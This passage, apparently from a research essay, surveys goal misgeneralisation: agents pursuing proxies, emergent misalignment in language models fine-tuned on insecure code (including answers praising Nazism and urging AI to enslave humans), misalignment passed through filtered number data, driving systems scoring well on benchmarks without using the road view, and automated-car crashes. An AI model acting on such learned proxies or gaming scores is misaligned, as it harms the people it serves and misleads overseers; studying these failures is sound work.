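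The same agent could also fail by losing its skill. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. An agent that is stuck or moving at random would usually score about 0 or 1. This agent's score was strongly negative when it followed the bad partner, so a skilful system with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that has lost its skill.

### Identical training, different behaviour

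*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that these failures can have a cause other than unfamiliar test conditions. The team, based mostly at Google, trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier with the same data and procedure, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the network's starting values. On the ordinary validation images, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of only about 0.1 percentage points.

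The researchers then tested all 50 copies on heavily pixelated versions of the same images. Average accuracy fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, over twenty times what it had been. The average fell because of distribution shift, since pixelation made the task harder for every copy. Shift alone doesn't explain the spread, because all the copies faced the same pixelated images. The training data didn't determine how a network should handle pixelation, so each copy's handling of it depended on its random seed. D'Amour and colleagues found little relation between a copy's score on the original images and its score on the altered ones, so choosing the copy with the best validation score wouldn't have helped much in finding one that handled pixelation well.

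Distribution shift can cause failures without any underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink may have carried information that the rest of the photograph lacked. If so, the most accurate possible network on those photographs would use the ink, and every well-trained network should have the same fault. With underspecification, a network that behaves properly elsewhere could score just as well, but nothing in the training procedure favors it.

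In a language example that comes closer to values, the team trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers then wrote sentences in which the correct answer was clear without knowing anyone's gender, and measured how closely each version's preferences followed the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the versions. A developer who cared about stereotyping couldn't have used the accuracy figures to tell whether they had a version with a high or low correlation.

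Agreement between retrained copies of a system is also weak evidence that it learned the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues found the same misdirected behaviour across several random seeds. In CoinRun, the training data were compatible with both "get the coin" and "run right", and training repeatedly produced agents that ran right. Retraining a system to see whether its behaviour changes can reveal an ambiguity, but it will miss a proxy that the system learns every time.

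### Narrow training with broad effects

These results are several years old, and most of the networks were small by present standards. Recent experiments with large language models have found a different pattern: training on one narrow task changed behaviour on many others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. No comment or warning accompanied the code. On held-out coding tasks, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, so by the usual test it had learned what it was trained to do.

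The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including praise for Nazi ideology and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call the effect "emergent misalignment".

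In one control, the researchers trained another model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. Since the code was the same in both cases, the researchers suggest that the difference came from the intent it seemed to express. Giving someone insecure code without telling them is malicious, but giving it to a teacher who asked for an example is not. On this reading, the original training data fitted both "write insecure code" and something like "harm the user", and a test made only of coding tasks could not show how much of the second the model had learned.

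The fine-tuned models could still hold a conversation and write code, but Betley and colleagues describe their bad behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, unlike the behaviour in CoinRun. The models still usually refused harmful requests, so they had not simply become more obedient. The researchers also warn that their questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

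Developers could easily miss the change. Some fine-tuned models seemed unaffected when Betley and colleagues asked them plain questions, but gave misaligned replies when asked to answer as Python code, which looked more like their training data. Inspecting the training data may not reveal the problem either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment.

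Other groups have reproduced the basic effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues obtained it with new narrowly harmful datasets and in models with as few as half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Their models' answers were coherent 99% of the time, compared with 67% in earlier work, so the effect is harder to dismiss as general damage to the model.

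The effect's stability and size are less certain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also induced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, and at first a few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once. But much of that recovery depended on the length of the responses in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the apparent amount of misalignment changed substantially when researchers scored identical answers with a different judge or threshold. The 20% and 50% figures rely on GPT-4o as the judge, so they are best treated as rough.

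Several groups explain the spread of misalignment by "personas", patterns of activity inside the network associated with a kind of character, such as a villain. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found such a pattern in a model before any fine-tuning. Suppressing it throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. This suggests that fine-tuning strengthens something the model learned in earlier training. The explanation is not settled, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such work relies on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals.

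Experiments also provide evidence about which solution training favours, a question that the proofs of non-identifiability leave open. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* shows that a model can learn a bad habit in one domain alone. It describes models that give bad medical advice but answer other questions normally, because the researchers added a penalty for changing behaviour in other domains. Without the penalty, training tends to produce broad misalignment, and *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that this broad solution is measurably more stable and more efficient. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules on one narrow task and found no strong example of a model that fitted the training data as well while staying better aligned in general.

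If a few thousand pieces of bad code can shift a model's behaviour across many subjects, examples of careful behaviour might teach it a general concern for people. But the experiments mostly concern harmful data, and the model's earlier training seems to determine what broader lesson it learns. A high score on the narrow task doesn't show which lesson the model learned.

### How far the results carry over to real systems

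Most of the experimenters chose the proxy and arranged the training so that little or nothing would contradict it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to display the failure, so those examples provide little evidence about how often it happens. But one clear case is enough to show that a system can do well on fresh examples from its training setting while skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. Some cases were also not designed to show the failure. The agent that followed its partner came from another team's ordinary training, and the GTA V drivers became worse after receiving information that any engineer might have thought useful. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the broad effects of narrow fine-tuning.

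The language experiments raise a similar concern about synthetic data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text related to the harmful personas and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. The danger may therefore be greater for developers who train on machine-written examples than for those who use ordinary text. Recorded driving may not have the same effect as either kind of text.

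Small agents are also a weak guide to large systems because broader training might make the intended rule easier to learn. The CoinRun agent was trained only on its game. In the image experiments, D'Amour and colleagues tested a larger classifier that had first learned from a much bigger image collection. It averaged 55.5% accuracy on pixelated images, against 19.7% for the smaller one, though its 30 copies still varied about nine times as much on those images as on the ordinary ones. Emergent misalignment, however, was most common in the strongest models Betley and colleagues tested and almost absent in weaker recent ones. Greater size makes some of these errors less common, but developers can't count on it to remove them all.

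The best practical objection is that more varied training data often fixes the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at going after it, and randomizing more levels helped further. The extra variety doesn't have to target the proxy directly. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a world with monsters, where it could pick up shields for protection. In training sessions of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always around, and the agent kept gathering shields after all the monsters were gone. Training in sessions of 100 steps, long enough to include some time without monsters, fixed this.

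These are real successes, and a company that trains on many cities and conditions will probably break many accidental links without noticing them. But the data must contain some exceptions to a link, and a few may not be enough to break it. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within the upper right corner, and the agent kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite large. The 2% figure isn't a general threshold either. In the driving logs that Xu and colleagues searched, the unusual scenes they kept made up about 0.03% of the miles, and only some of those scenes would distinguish a car that protects people from one that responds to shapes.

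Engineers can collect more examples of rare scenes, but only scenes that occur somewhere and that someone thinks to look for. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the Covid pandemic for a woman who always met her friends in restaurants. The goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange what she would prefer" would both have led to the same bookings, so more years of the same diary would not have shown which goal the assistant had learned.

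## Driving benchmarks: matching human drivers and driving well

Researchers can test whether a system that matches human drivers also drives well by letting it drive, usually in a simulator. They have compared the results of such tests with validation scores for years, so there is a fair amount of evidence about how well a close match predicts good driving. But someone has to decide what counts as driving well, and a system can satisfy the resulting scoring rule without serving its purpose.

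### Scoring a plan against a recording

In an open-loop test, such as the one Waymo built from its driving logs, a system plans a path and a program compares it with the path the recorded driver took. The usual score is the average distance between the two, often called L2 error. The plan has no effect on the images that follow, which come from the same log, so the system always starts from a place the recorded driver chose.

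Distance from the recorded path is a crude measure of a plan's quality. Suppose the recorded driver left 50 centimetres between the car and a parked van. A plan that passes 60 centimetres farther from the van and one that passes 60 centimetres closer have the same error, but the closer one hits the van.

In a closed-loop test, the system drives, and its actions affect what it sees next. If it steers slightly left, the next images show the road from slightly farther left. Testing an unproven system this way on public roads is expensive and dangerous, so researchers mostly use simulators such as CARLA, where Kieto's policy drove.

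### How small errors grow

A car that drifts left may reach a position that no recorded driver was in. Its training data contain no example of how to get back from there, so it is more likely to make another error, which takes it farther off course.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper limit on the damage, which two of its authors had proved earlier. Suppose a drive has *T* steps, each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy departs from the expert's action with average probability ε in the situations the expert meets. On average, the policy then makes about *T*ε initial errors per drive. Each can lead to an unfamiliar situation, where the policy may keep making errors until the drive ends, at a cost of up to *T*, so the maximum extra cost is *T*²ε.

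With an error rate of 0.0001 and 100 steps, *T*²ε is 1. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the total would be *T*ε, or 0.01. So the same validation score is compatible with two results that differ by a factor of 100, and the gap widens on longer drives. At Kieto's 20 actions a second, 100 steps last five seconds. Over a minute, or 1,200 steps, the two figures are 144 and 0.12.

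This is a worst case, although Ross and colleagues note that some problems do reach it. A car half a metre off centre can usually steer back if it has learned how. Ross and colleagues therefore let the learner drive, ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, add the answers to the training data and repeat. If the expert could recover from any single mistake at a small fixed cost, the expected cost then grows roughly in proportion to *T*.

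The bound holds however the costs are assigned, even if only injuries count. A policy that copied a careful driver closely enough would injure few people on the same roads, whatever rule it followed. Compounding error is a failure of skill, so when it causes a car to drift off the road, we learn little about what the car would have protected.

### Comparing validation error with driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer in the CARLA simulator, varying the training data, network depth and training method. They tested each network at several stages of training, both on recorded drives and on 25 trips through a town with other cars and pedestrians. In a town and weather new to the networks, the correlation between steering error on the recorded drives and the share of trips completed had a magnitude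 of only 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

That figure covers only the half of the results with the lowest steering errors, and leaving out the worse half tends to lower a correlation. Still, developers mostly use validation scores to choose among good candidates. When Codevilla and colleagues used the standard error measure to pick the best-driving network from a small group, they picked correctly in 6 of 12 cases.

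Two of the networks had similar errors on recordings. One completed most of its trips, but the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. One large steering error in a bend can cause a crash but barely change the average error over thousands of images.

Codevilla and colleagues raised the correlation substantially, to 0.77, by adding validation images from two side cameras angled 30 degrees left and right. These images resemble what a car would see after going off course, so the improvement suggests that much of the gap comes from situations that ordinary recordings leave out. However, the networks only steered, while the simulator's expert controlled the throttle and brake, so these results don't show whether a network would brake for a person.

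Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports a closer relationship between open-loop and closed-loop performance. Waymo's researchers tested models of different sizes in simulated traffic, where some vehicles replayed recordings and others had learned to imitate drivers. As training used more computing power, open-loop error fell along a smooth curve, and so did the number of closed-loop failures. The researchers suggest that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

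The two results are compatible because Waymo compared models from a single series and adjusted them to be about equally assertive, whereas Codevilla and colleagues deliberately varied how they built and trained their networks. A developer can probably trust a falling open-loop error more when enlarging one design than when choosing between designs. Neither result shows what governs the models' driving, since a larger model could make fewer errors of every kind and still brake for shapes.

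### Scoring well without looking at the road

For several years, many researchers ranked end-to-end driving systems by their open-loop scores on nuScenes, the collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave a small network only the car's speed, acceleration and heading and a command such as "turn left". Without cameras or any information about other road users, the network planned positions that were on average 0.35 metres from the recorded ones. UniAD and VAD, two leading systems that used cameras as well as the car's own motion, had average errors of 0.46 and 0.37 metres. The small network's plans led to about as few collisions with the recorded traffic as theirs did.

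An even simpler rule, to keep going straight at the current speed, had an average error of 0.83 metres. This rule beat versions of UniAD and VAD that relied on their cameras and received no motion data.

This is mostly because of what the recordings contain. Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of the nuScenes data show a car driving straight ahead, where its current motion is an excellent guide to the next three seconds. A driver who has already started braking for a pedestrian will probably keep braking, so a network can predict the stop from the car's speed, which already reflects the driver's decision, without detecting the pedestrian.

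Systems with cameras could take the same shortcut. VAD could no longer detect anything when Li and colleagues replaced all its camera images with blank ones, but its path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they left the images alone and told VAD that the car was stationary, it planned to stay almost where it was. The cameras did make some difference, because the blank images raised the collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54%, but the path error showed little of that difference.

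These results show that a good open-loop score on nuScenes was poor evidence that a system used information about its surroundings, and a system that doesn't use that information cannot be protecting the people in front of it. They don't suggest that a car can drive without that information.

The shortcut works much less well in harder scenes. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 15 Beijing intersections in CARLA and filled them with traffic from 800 real scenes recorded by roadside cameras. They trained five systems on half of the scenes and tested them on other scenes, in both open and closed loop. AD-MLP is another small network without cameras. The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a car fails to finish its route or commits an offence.

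| System | Average path error | Driving score | Successful drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.89 m | 62.29 | 35% |
| MomAD | 0.98 m | 60.98 | 30% |
| UniAD | 1.08 m | 77.62 | 47% |
| TCP | 2.56 m | 48.47 | 10% |
| AD-MLP | 8.36 m | 29.01 | 1% |

The path error correctly identifies the two worst drivers, but among the other three, the system with the largest error drove best. Yu and colleagues conclude that open-loop tests still have some value when the scenes are varied enough, but that they cannot replace closed-loop tests. That seems a fair reading, though it is based on only five systems.

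Even in this closed-loop test, the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does, because Yu and colleagues considered existing simulated drivers too unreliable for busy intersections. If the tested car braked for a man lying in the lane, a recorded car behind it would not slow down.

### What ChauffeurNet needed besides imitation

In *ChauffeurNet*, Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on 30 million examples from about 60 days of driving. They made its task easier by replacing raw camera images with an overhead view of the road that showed other road users as boxes. When it learned by imitation alone, the network would still get stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit the car, when it could have edged past.

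As part of the remedy, Bansal and colleagues showed the network how to recover. They took recorded paths and, partway along, shifted the car by up to half a metre and turned it by up to 60 degrees, then drew a smooth path back to where the driver had ended up. They also hid the car's past motion in half of the training examples. Otherwise, they explain, the network could learn to stop at a stop sign only when it saw that the car was already slowing down.

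The other part was to train the network on what to avoid. The recordings contained no collisions, so they showed only implicitly that collisions should be avoided, and Bansal and colleagues expected this lesson to generalise poorly. They therefore added penalties for bad outcomes such as collisions, and let some of the altered paths run into other road users so that the collision penalty would apply during training. With these additions, ChauffeurNet drove a real car through turns, stop signs and traffic lights. Bansal and colleagues also report that the network responded to the right causes in their experiments.

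With this penalty, engineers supplied by hand something that 60 days of careful driving had not reliably taught the network. But the penalty only roughly measures harm. A program divides the overhead view into small squares, multiplies the probability that the car will occupy each square by 1 if another road user is there and 0 if not, and averages the results. The penalty therefore depends on the area of overlap. A pedestrian's box might cover half a square metre, while a scrape 20 centimetres deep along five metres of a lorry covers one square metre, so the scrape would receive twice the penalty of running the pedestrian over.

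Presumably nobody at Waymo believed that. The penalty discourages any overlap, which is enough when the car can avoid both the pedestrian and the lorry. It would give the wrong answer only when the car had to hit one of them, and such cases are rare in recorded driving.

### Replacing distance with rules

Researchers have responded to the weakness of distance scores by writing down what a good plan should do. The NAVSIM benchmark takes a four-second plan from real recorded traffic and calculates

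score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12.

NC measures whether the plan avoids collisions for which the car would be at fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable road. A serious failure on either reduces the whole score to zero. The remaining terms are the time left before a possible collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress along the route (EP). The car doesn't replan after acting on its plan, and other road users don't react to it, so NAVSIM is still open-loop in that it doesn't test whether the car's errors compound.

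This is clearly closer to what people want from a driver than distance from a recording. A plan that passes the parked van at a greater distance no longer loses marks for differing from the recorded path. But someone had to decide what "at fault" means in the formula, and that progress should count two and a half times as much as comfort. A plan that goes nowhere but is otherwise perfect can get 7/12, or 58%, of full marks. A later version waives the penalty for breaking a rule if the human driver in the recording broke it too. That makes sense if the driver crossed a line to get around an obstacle, but less sense if the driver ran a red light.

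Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, checked whether such rules predict driving better than distance does. They collected published results for systems tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA. The rank correlation between NAVSIM's score and Bench2Drive's driving score was 0.90, where 1 would mean that both scores put the systems in the same order. For plain path error, using an overlapping group of seven systems, the relationship with the driving score was so weak that chance alone would produce one at least as strong more than 40% of the time.

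The improvement is probably real, but only eight systems had complete results on both benchmarks. By a standard approximation, the true correlation is between about 0.5 and 0.98. The systems also differed in their sensors and training data. Wang and colleagues write that the close relationship in Waymo's scaling study does not hold across different designs, so neither figure can substitute for the other.

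The two benchmarks ranked 3 of the 28 possible pairs of systems in opposite orders. SafeDrive, a system built to reason carefully about safety, came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, saying that SafeDrive drives slowly enough to incur penalties in closed loop. Their figures fit this explanation poorly. On NAVSIM, SafeDrive made more progress than either of the two systems that overtook it, and scored better than both on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. The version of Bench2Drive used for this comparison records slow driving separately and does not deduct points for it. Either SafeDrive had a problem in CARLA that NAVSIM's rules do not measure, or its drop was partly bad luck, since repeated runs of one system can differ by about 5 points and the gaps to the two systems were 7 and 9.

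Of the parts of NAVSIM's score, progress best predicted closed-loop driving, with a correlation of 0.83. Avoiding collisions, the part closest to protecting people, had a correlation of only 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on avoiding collisions, so there was little difference between them to compare. A developer could easily conclude, wrongly, that avoiding collisions is unimportant and work on progress instead.

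### What a driving score counts

Bench2Drive's driving score for a route is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each offence. Wang and colleagues list factors of 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. The final score is the average over all routes.

Running two red lights multiplies the score by 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, which lowers the score slightly more than the 0.5 multiplier for hitting a pedestrian. A car that finished every route but hit one pedestrian on each would score 50. In the results Wang and colleagues collected, UniAD scored about 46 and VAD about 42.

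Suppose the fallen man is lying across the only lane, 40% of the way along a route. The harm-avoiding car stops and waits. Eventually the simulator ends the run because the car is blocked, and it scores 40. A car that drives over him and finishes the route scores 50.

The benchmark's designers can't have intended this ranking. They wanted a number that would separate better systems from worse ones over many ordinary routes, and it may well do that. Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, which counts only routes finished without any offence, and both cars score zero on it. Someone who watched the two runs could easily tell the cars apart, but the scoring rule discards the evidence for this that the closed-loop test produces.

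Combining several measures helps less than one might hope, because the measures can conflict. In the experiments by Codevilla and colleagues, the average distance a network covered towards its goal had a correlation of only 0.44 with the distance it drove between offences. Li and colleagues found a sharper conflict on nuScenes. UniAD had an extra step that adjusted its planned path to avoid other road users. The step reduced collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised collisions with the kerb from 1.72% to 7.83%, because the adjustment ignored where the road ended. Li and colleagues introduced the kerb measure, and they point out that it is also flawed, because a car that barely moves does very well on it.

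Standing still was also the best way to earn a high comfort score on Bench2Drive. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems and found a correlation of 0.97 between the comfort score and the share of time a car spent stationary. UniAD and VAD had the two highest comfort scores and the two lowest driving scores, and they stood still nearly half the time.

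Some of this came from programming errors. Bench2Drive took its limits on acceleration, jolting and turning from another benchmark, but its software compared figures in degrees with limits in radians, which made some turning figures 57 times too large. It also assumed 10 measurements a second when CARLA recorded 20. As a result, almost all real driving counted as uncomfortable. Correcting such errors reduced the correlation with standing still to 0.66, which is still high.

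The rest came from the choice to measure comfort by time. The software divided each drive into one-second pieces and reported the share that were comfortable, so a parked car counted as comfortable every second. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues divided the route by distance instead, the correlation fell to 0.06. They note that this confirms only that the change worked as designed, not that their version measures comfort.

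They also found that the test software had been doing some of the steering. A driving system plans a path, and a separate controller turns that path into steering. Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes steered towards the next point on the route instead of along the planned path, and in some scenarios it did so more than half the time. On a set of ten routes, preventing this cut UniAD's driving score from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's stayed at about 52.

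On the same ten routes, a program that ignored every sensor, drove at a constant 5 metres a second and steered towards the next point on the route scored 48.57. Under the default settings, UniAD and VAD scored less than five points higher. The set of routes is small, and UniAD and VAD each completed three successfully, while the program completed two. Even so, moving from open-loop to closed-loop testing had not removed the problem that Li and colleagues found on nuScenes, where a system could score nearly as well as the leaders without using any view of the road.

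### Human ratings and scores used as rewards

Researchers can avoid writing a formula by asking people which driving they prefer. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a move towards tests of this kind, including WOD-E2E, the Waymo dataset of rare and difficult scenes that Xu and colleagues built. Besides measuring distance from the recorded path, WOD-E2E scores driving by human raters' preferences. The preference score improves on distance alone because several paths through a scene can be good, and the recorded driver took only one of them.

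A rating measures approval, and raters can notice things that no one thought to put in a formula, such as a car edging towards a person who is slow to cross. Raters can also make mistakes, such as preferring a smooth pass to a sudden stop without noticing a child between two parked cars. Rating a planned path also has the limits of any open-loop test, because the car never has to respond to the results of its plan.

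Nor can raters tell the two imaginary cars apart unless the test includes a scene where the cars would choose different paths.

Scores can become weaker evidence once developers train on them. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for improving a system after it has learned to imitate drivers, and reports that a common one is to use a benchmark's score, such as NAVSIM's, directly as the reward. Developers have good reasons to do this, because imitation alone gives a system little practice in recovering from mistakes, and two paths equally far from the recorded one can differ greatly in how hard the car brakes.

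Yang and colleagues also warn that fixed rules often miss the quality of an interaction, such as whether a car gives way at the right moment. Some developers therefore train a second model to predict human preferences and use its predictions as the reward. This may capture more of what people care about, but the car then learns from a model that has proxies of its own, rather than directly from people's judgements.

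A system trained to maximise NAVSIM's score should do well on NAVSIM, even on scenes that developers held back, whether it has learned to avoid harm or only to satisfy the scoring formula. Both kinds of system will get the same high score when the driving that best avoids harm also scores highest. When other driving scores higher, the system that learned only the formula will do better.

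## Automated cars on public roads: incidents and crash records

When an automated car hits someone or breaks a traffic law, investigators sometimes publish what its sensors detected and what its software did next. These reports describe real events on public streets rather than invented scenarios. They are messier evidence than the experiments, though, because only some of the car's parts are learned. Engineers wrote others as explicit rules, and remote staff can answer the car's queries while it drives.

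A failure can therefore have several explanations. The software may have misperceived the scene, engineers may have left out a rule, the car may have lacked the skill to carry out a sensible plan, or the system may have prioritized something less important over safety. Only a wrong priority bears directly on values, and if an engineer programmed that priority, it is not evidence of what the car learned from human driving.

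### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

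The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classed her as a vehicle, then alternated between "vehicle" and "unknown object", and later classed her as a bicycle. Each change of label erased the record of her earlier positions, so the software repeatedly lost track of her direction. For most of those 5.6 seconds it predicted that she would stay still or continue along the neighbouring lane. It never classed her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not account for jaywalkers.

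The software finally predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, and two more rules took effect. The first delayed braking by one second in any emergency, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. Under the second, if the hardest braking the software allowed could not prevent a collision, the car was to slow gently and sound an alarm for the human operator, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The operator had spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

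Police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road. From 43 mph, it would need about 21 metres to stop, and it had about 22 metres left when its software predicted the collision. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

The crash had several causes. The changing labels were a perception failure, the software had no rule for jaywalkers, and the one-second delay put smooth driving ahead of stopping when stopping mattered most. Uber's engineers chose that priority deliberately and relied on the operator as a backup. The NTSB names the operator's distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety procedures contributing. The crash is therefore weak evidence about what a network learns from human drivers. It does show that engineers can write a proxy into a car's software by hand, because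 software that expects people to cross only at crosswalks has much the same weakness as the imaginary car that brakes for shapes.

Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, added jaywalking as a possible goal for pedestrians and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

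### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The first vehicle was in the next lane, one car length ahead of the Cruise car, according to Carrier Management (2024). The Cruise car hit her too, then pulled forward and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

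Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why the car had moved. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's position wrong. Because of these errors, the car drove on when it should have made an emergency stop.

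On this account, the failure was one of perception, and the car would have stayed put if its software had located her correctly. But most people who had just hit someone and could no longer see her would not move the car, because she might be underneath. Suppose waiting would block the lane for five minutes, and the driver considers running someone over as bad as a million seconds of delay. Then a 1 in 3,000 chance that she is under the car is enough reason to wait. Exponent's findings do not establish whether Cruise's software gave that chance too little weight or never estimated it.

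The evidence is also not fully independent. Koopman (2024), an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, notes that the published technical analysis is redacted. Cruise released it with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company had dealt with regulators, and Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits that October. It said one reason was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

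A less serious Cruise crash is a better example of a proxy. In March 2023, one of the company's cars ran into the back of an articulated bus. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former safety adviser to the US government, reports that Cruise blamed a model that had estimated where the bus ended from the length of a normal bus. The model had also rejected laser readings that showed the true position. Normal bus length must have been a reliable proxy for nearly every bus the car had encountered. But the mistake was about the bus's position, so even a car that strongly valued not hitting buses could have made it.

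### Waymo and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began slowing or stopping for these buses and then driving on too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Waymo's cars have features meant to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. While a car waited for a school bus, its software could classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way.

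This is the clearest case of a wrong priority among these incidents. The cars were stopping for the bus, and Waymo says its fix keeps the software from ranking "don't block other vehicles" above "stay put for the bus".

The cars had the same features earlier, but this behaviour appeared only after Waymo released software on 20 August 2025 with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Based on the new predictions, the software determined that the car was in the way. Under the old ones, the two aims apparently did not conflict at school buses, so no number of correct stops could have shown which would take priority.

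Waymo wrote a fix that underwent "successful validation", according to the filing, and had installed it on all 3,067 affected systems by 17 November. The violations continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had documented 23 by late January. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of the fix because most of the incidents it had identified had happened after the installation was complete.

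This majority does not show that the fix failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and nearly a year then passed before NHTSA opened its review, so even a much lower rate of violations could have produced more in total after the fix. Waymo replied that its cars have had no citations since March, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on the small blog Bot Mutiny. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents.

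At least one of them had a different cause. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students on 12 January 2026. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo software sent the company's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed, an agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo car drove on while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

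Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger vehicles. A car trained to imitate recordings of those five would also learn to drive past. The Waymo car at first did better than they did, but a person then gave it the wrong answer. The software contributed by being uncertain about the signals and ready to act on the reply. A count of violations would not distinguish this incident from the early departures of the previous autumn.

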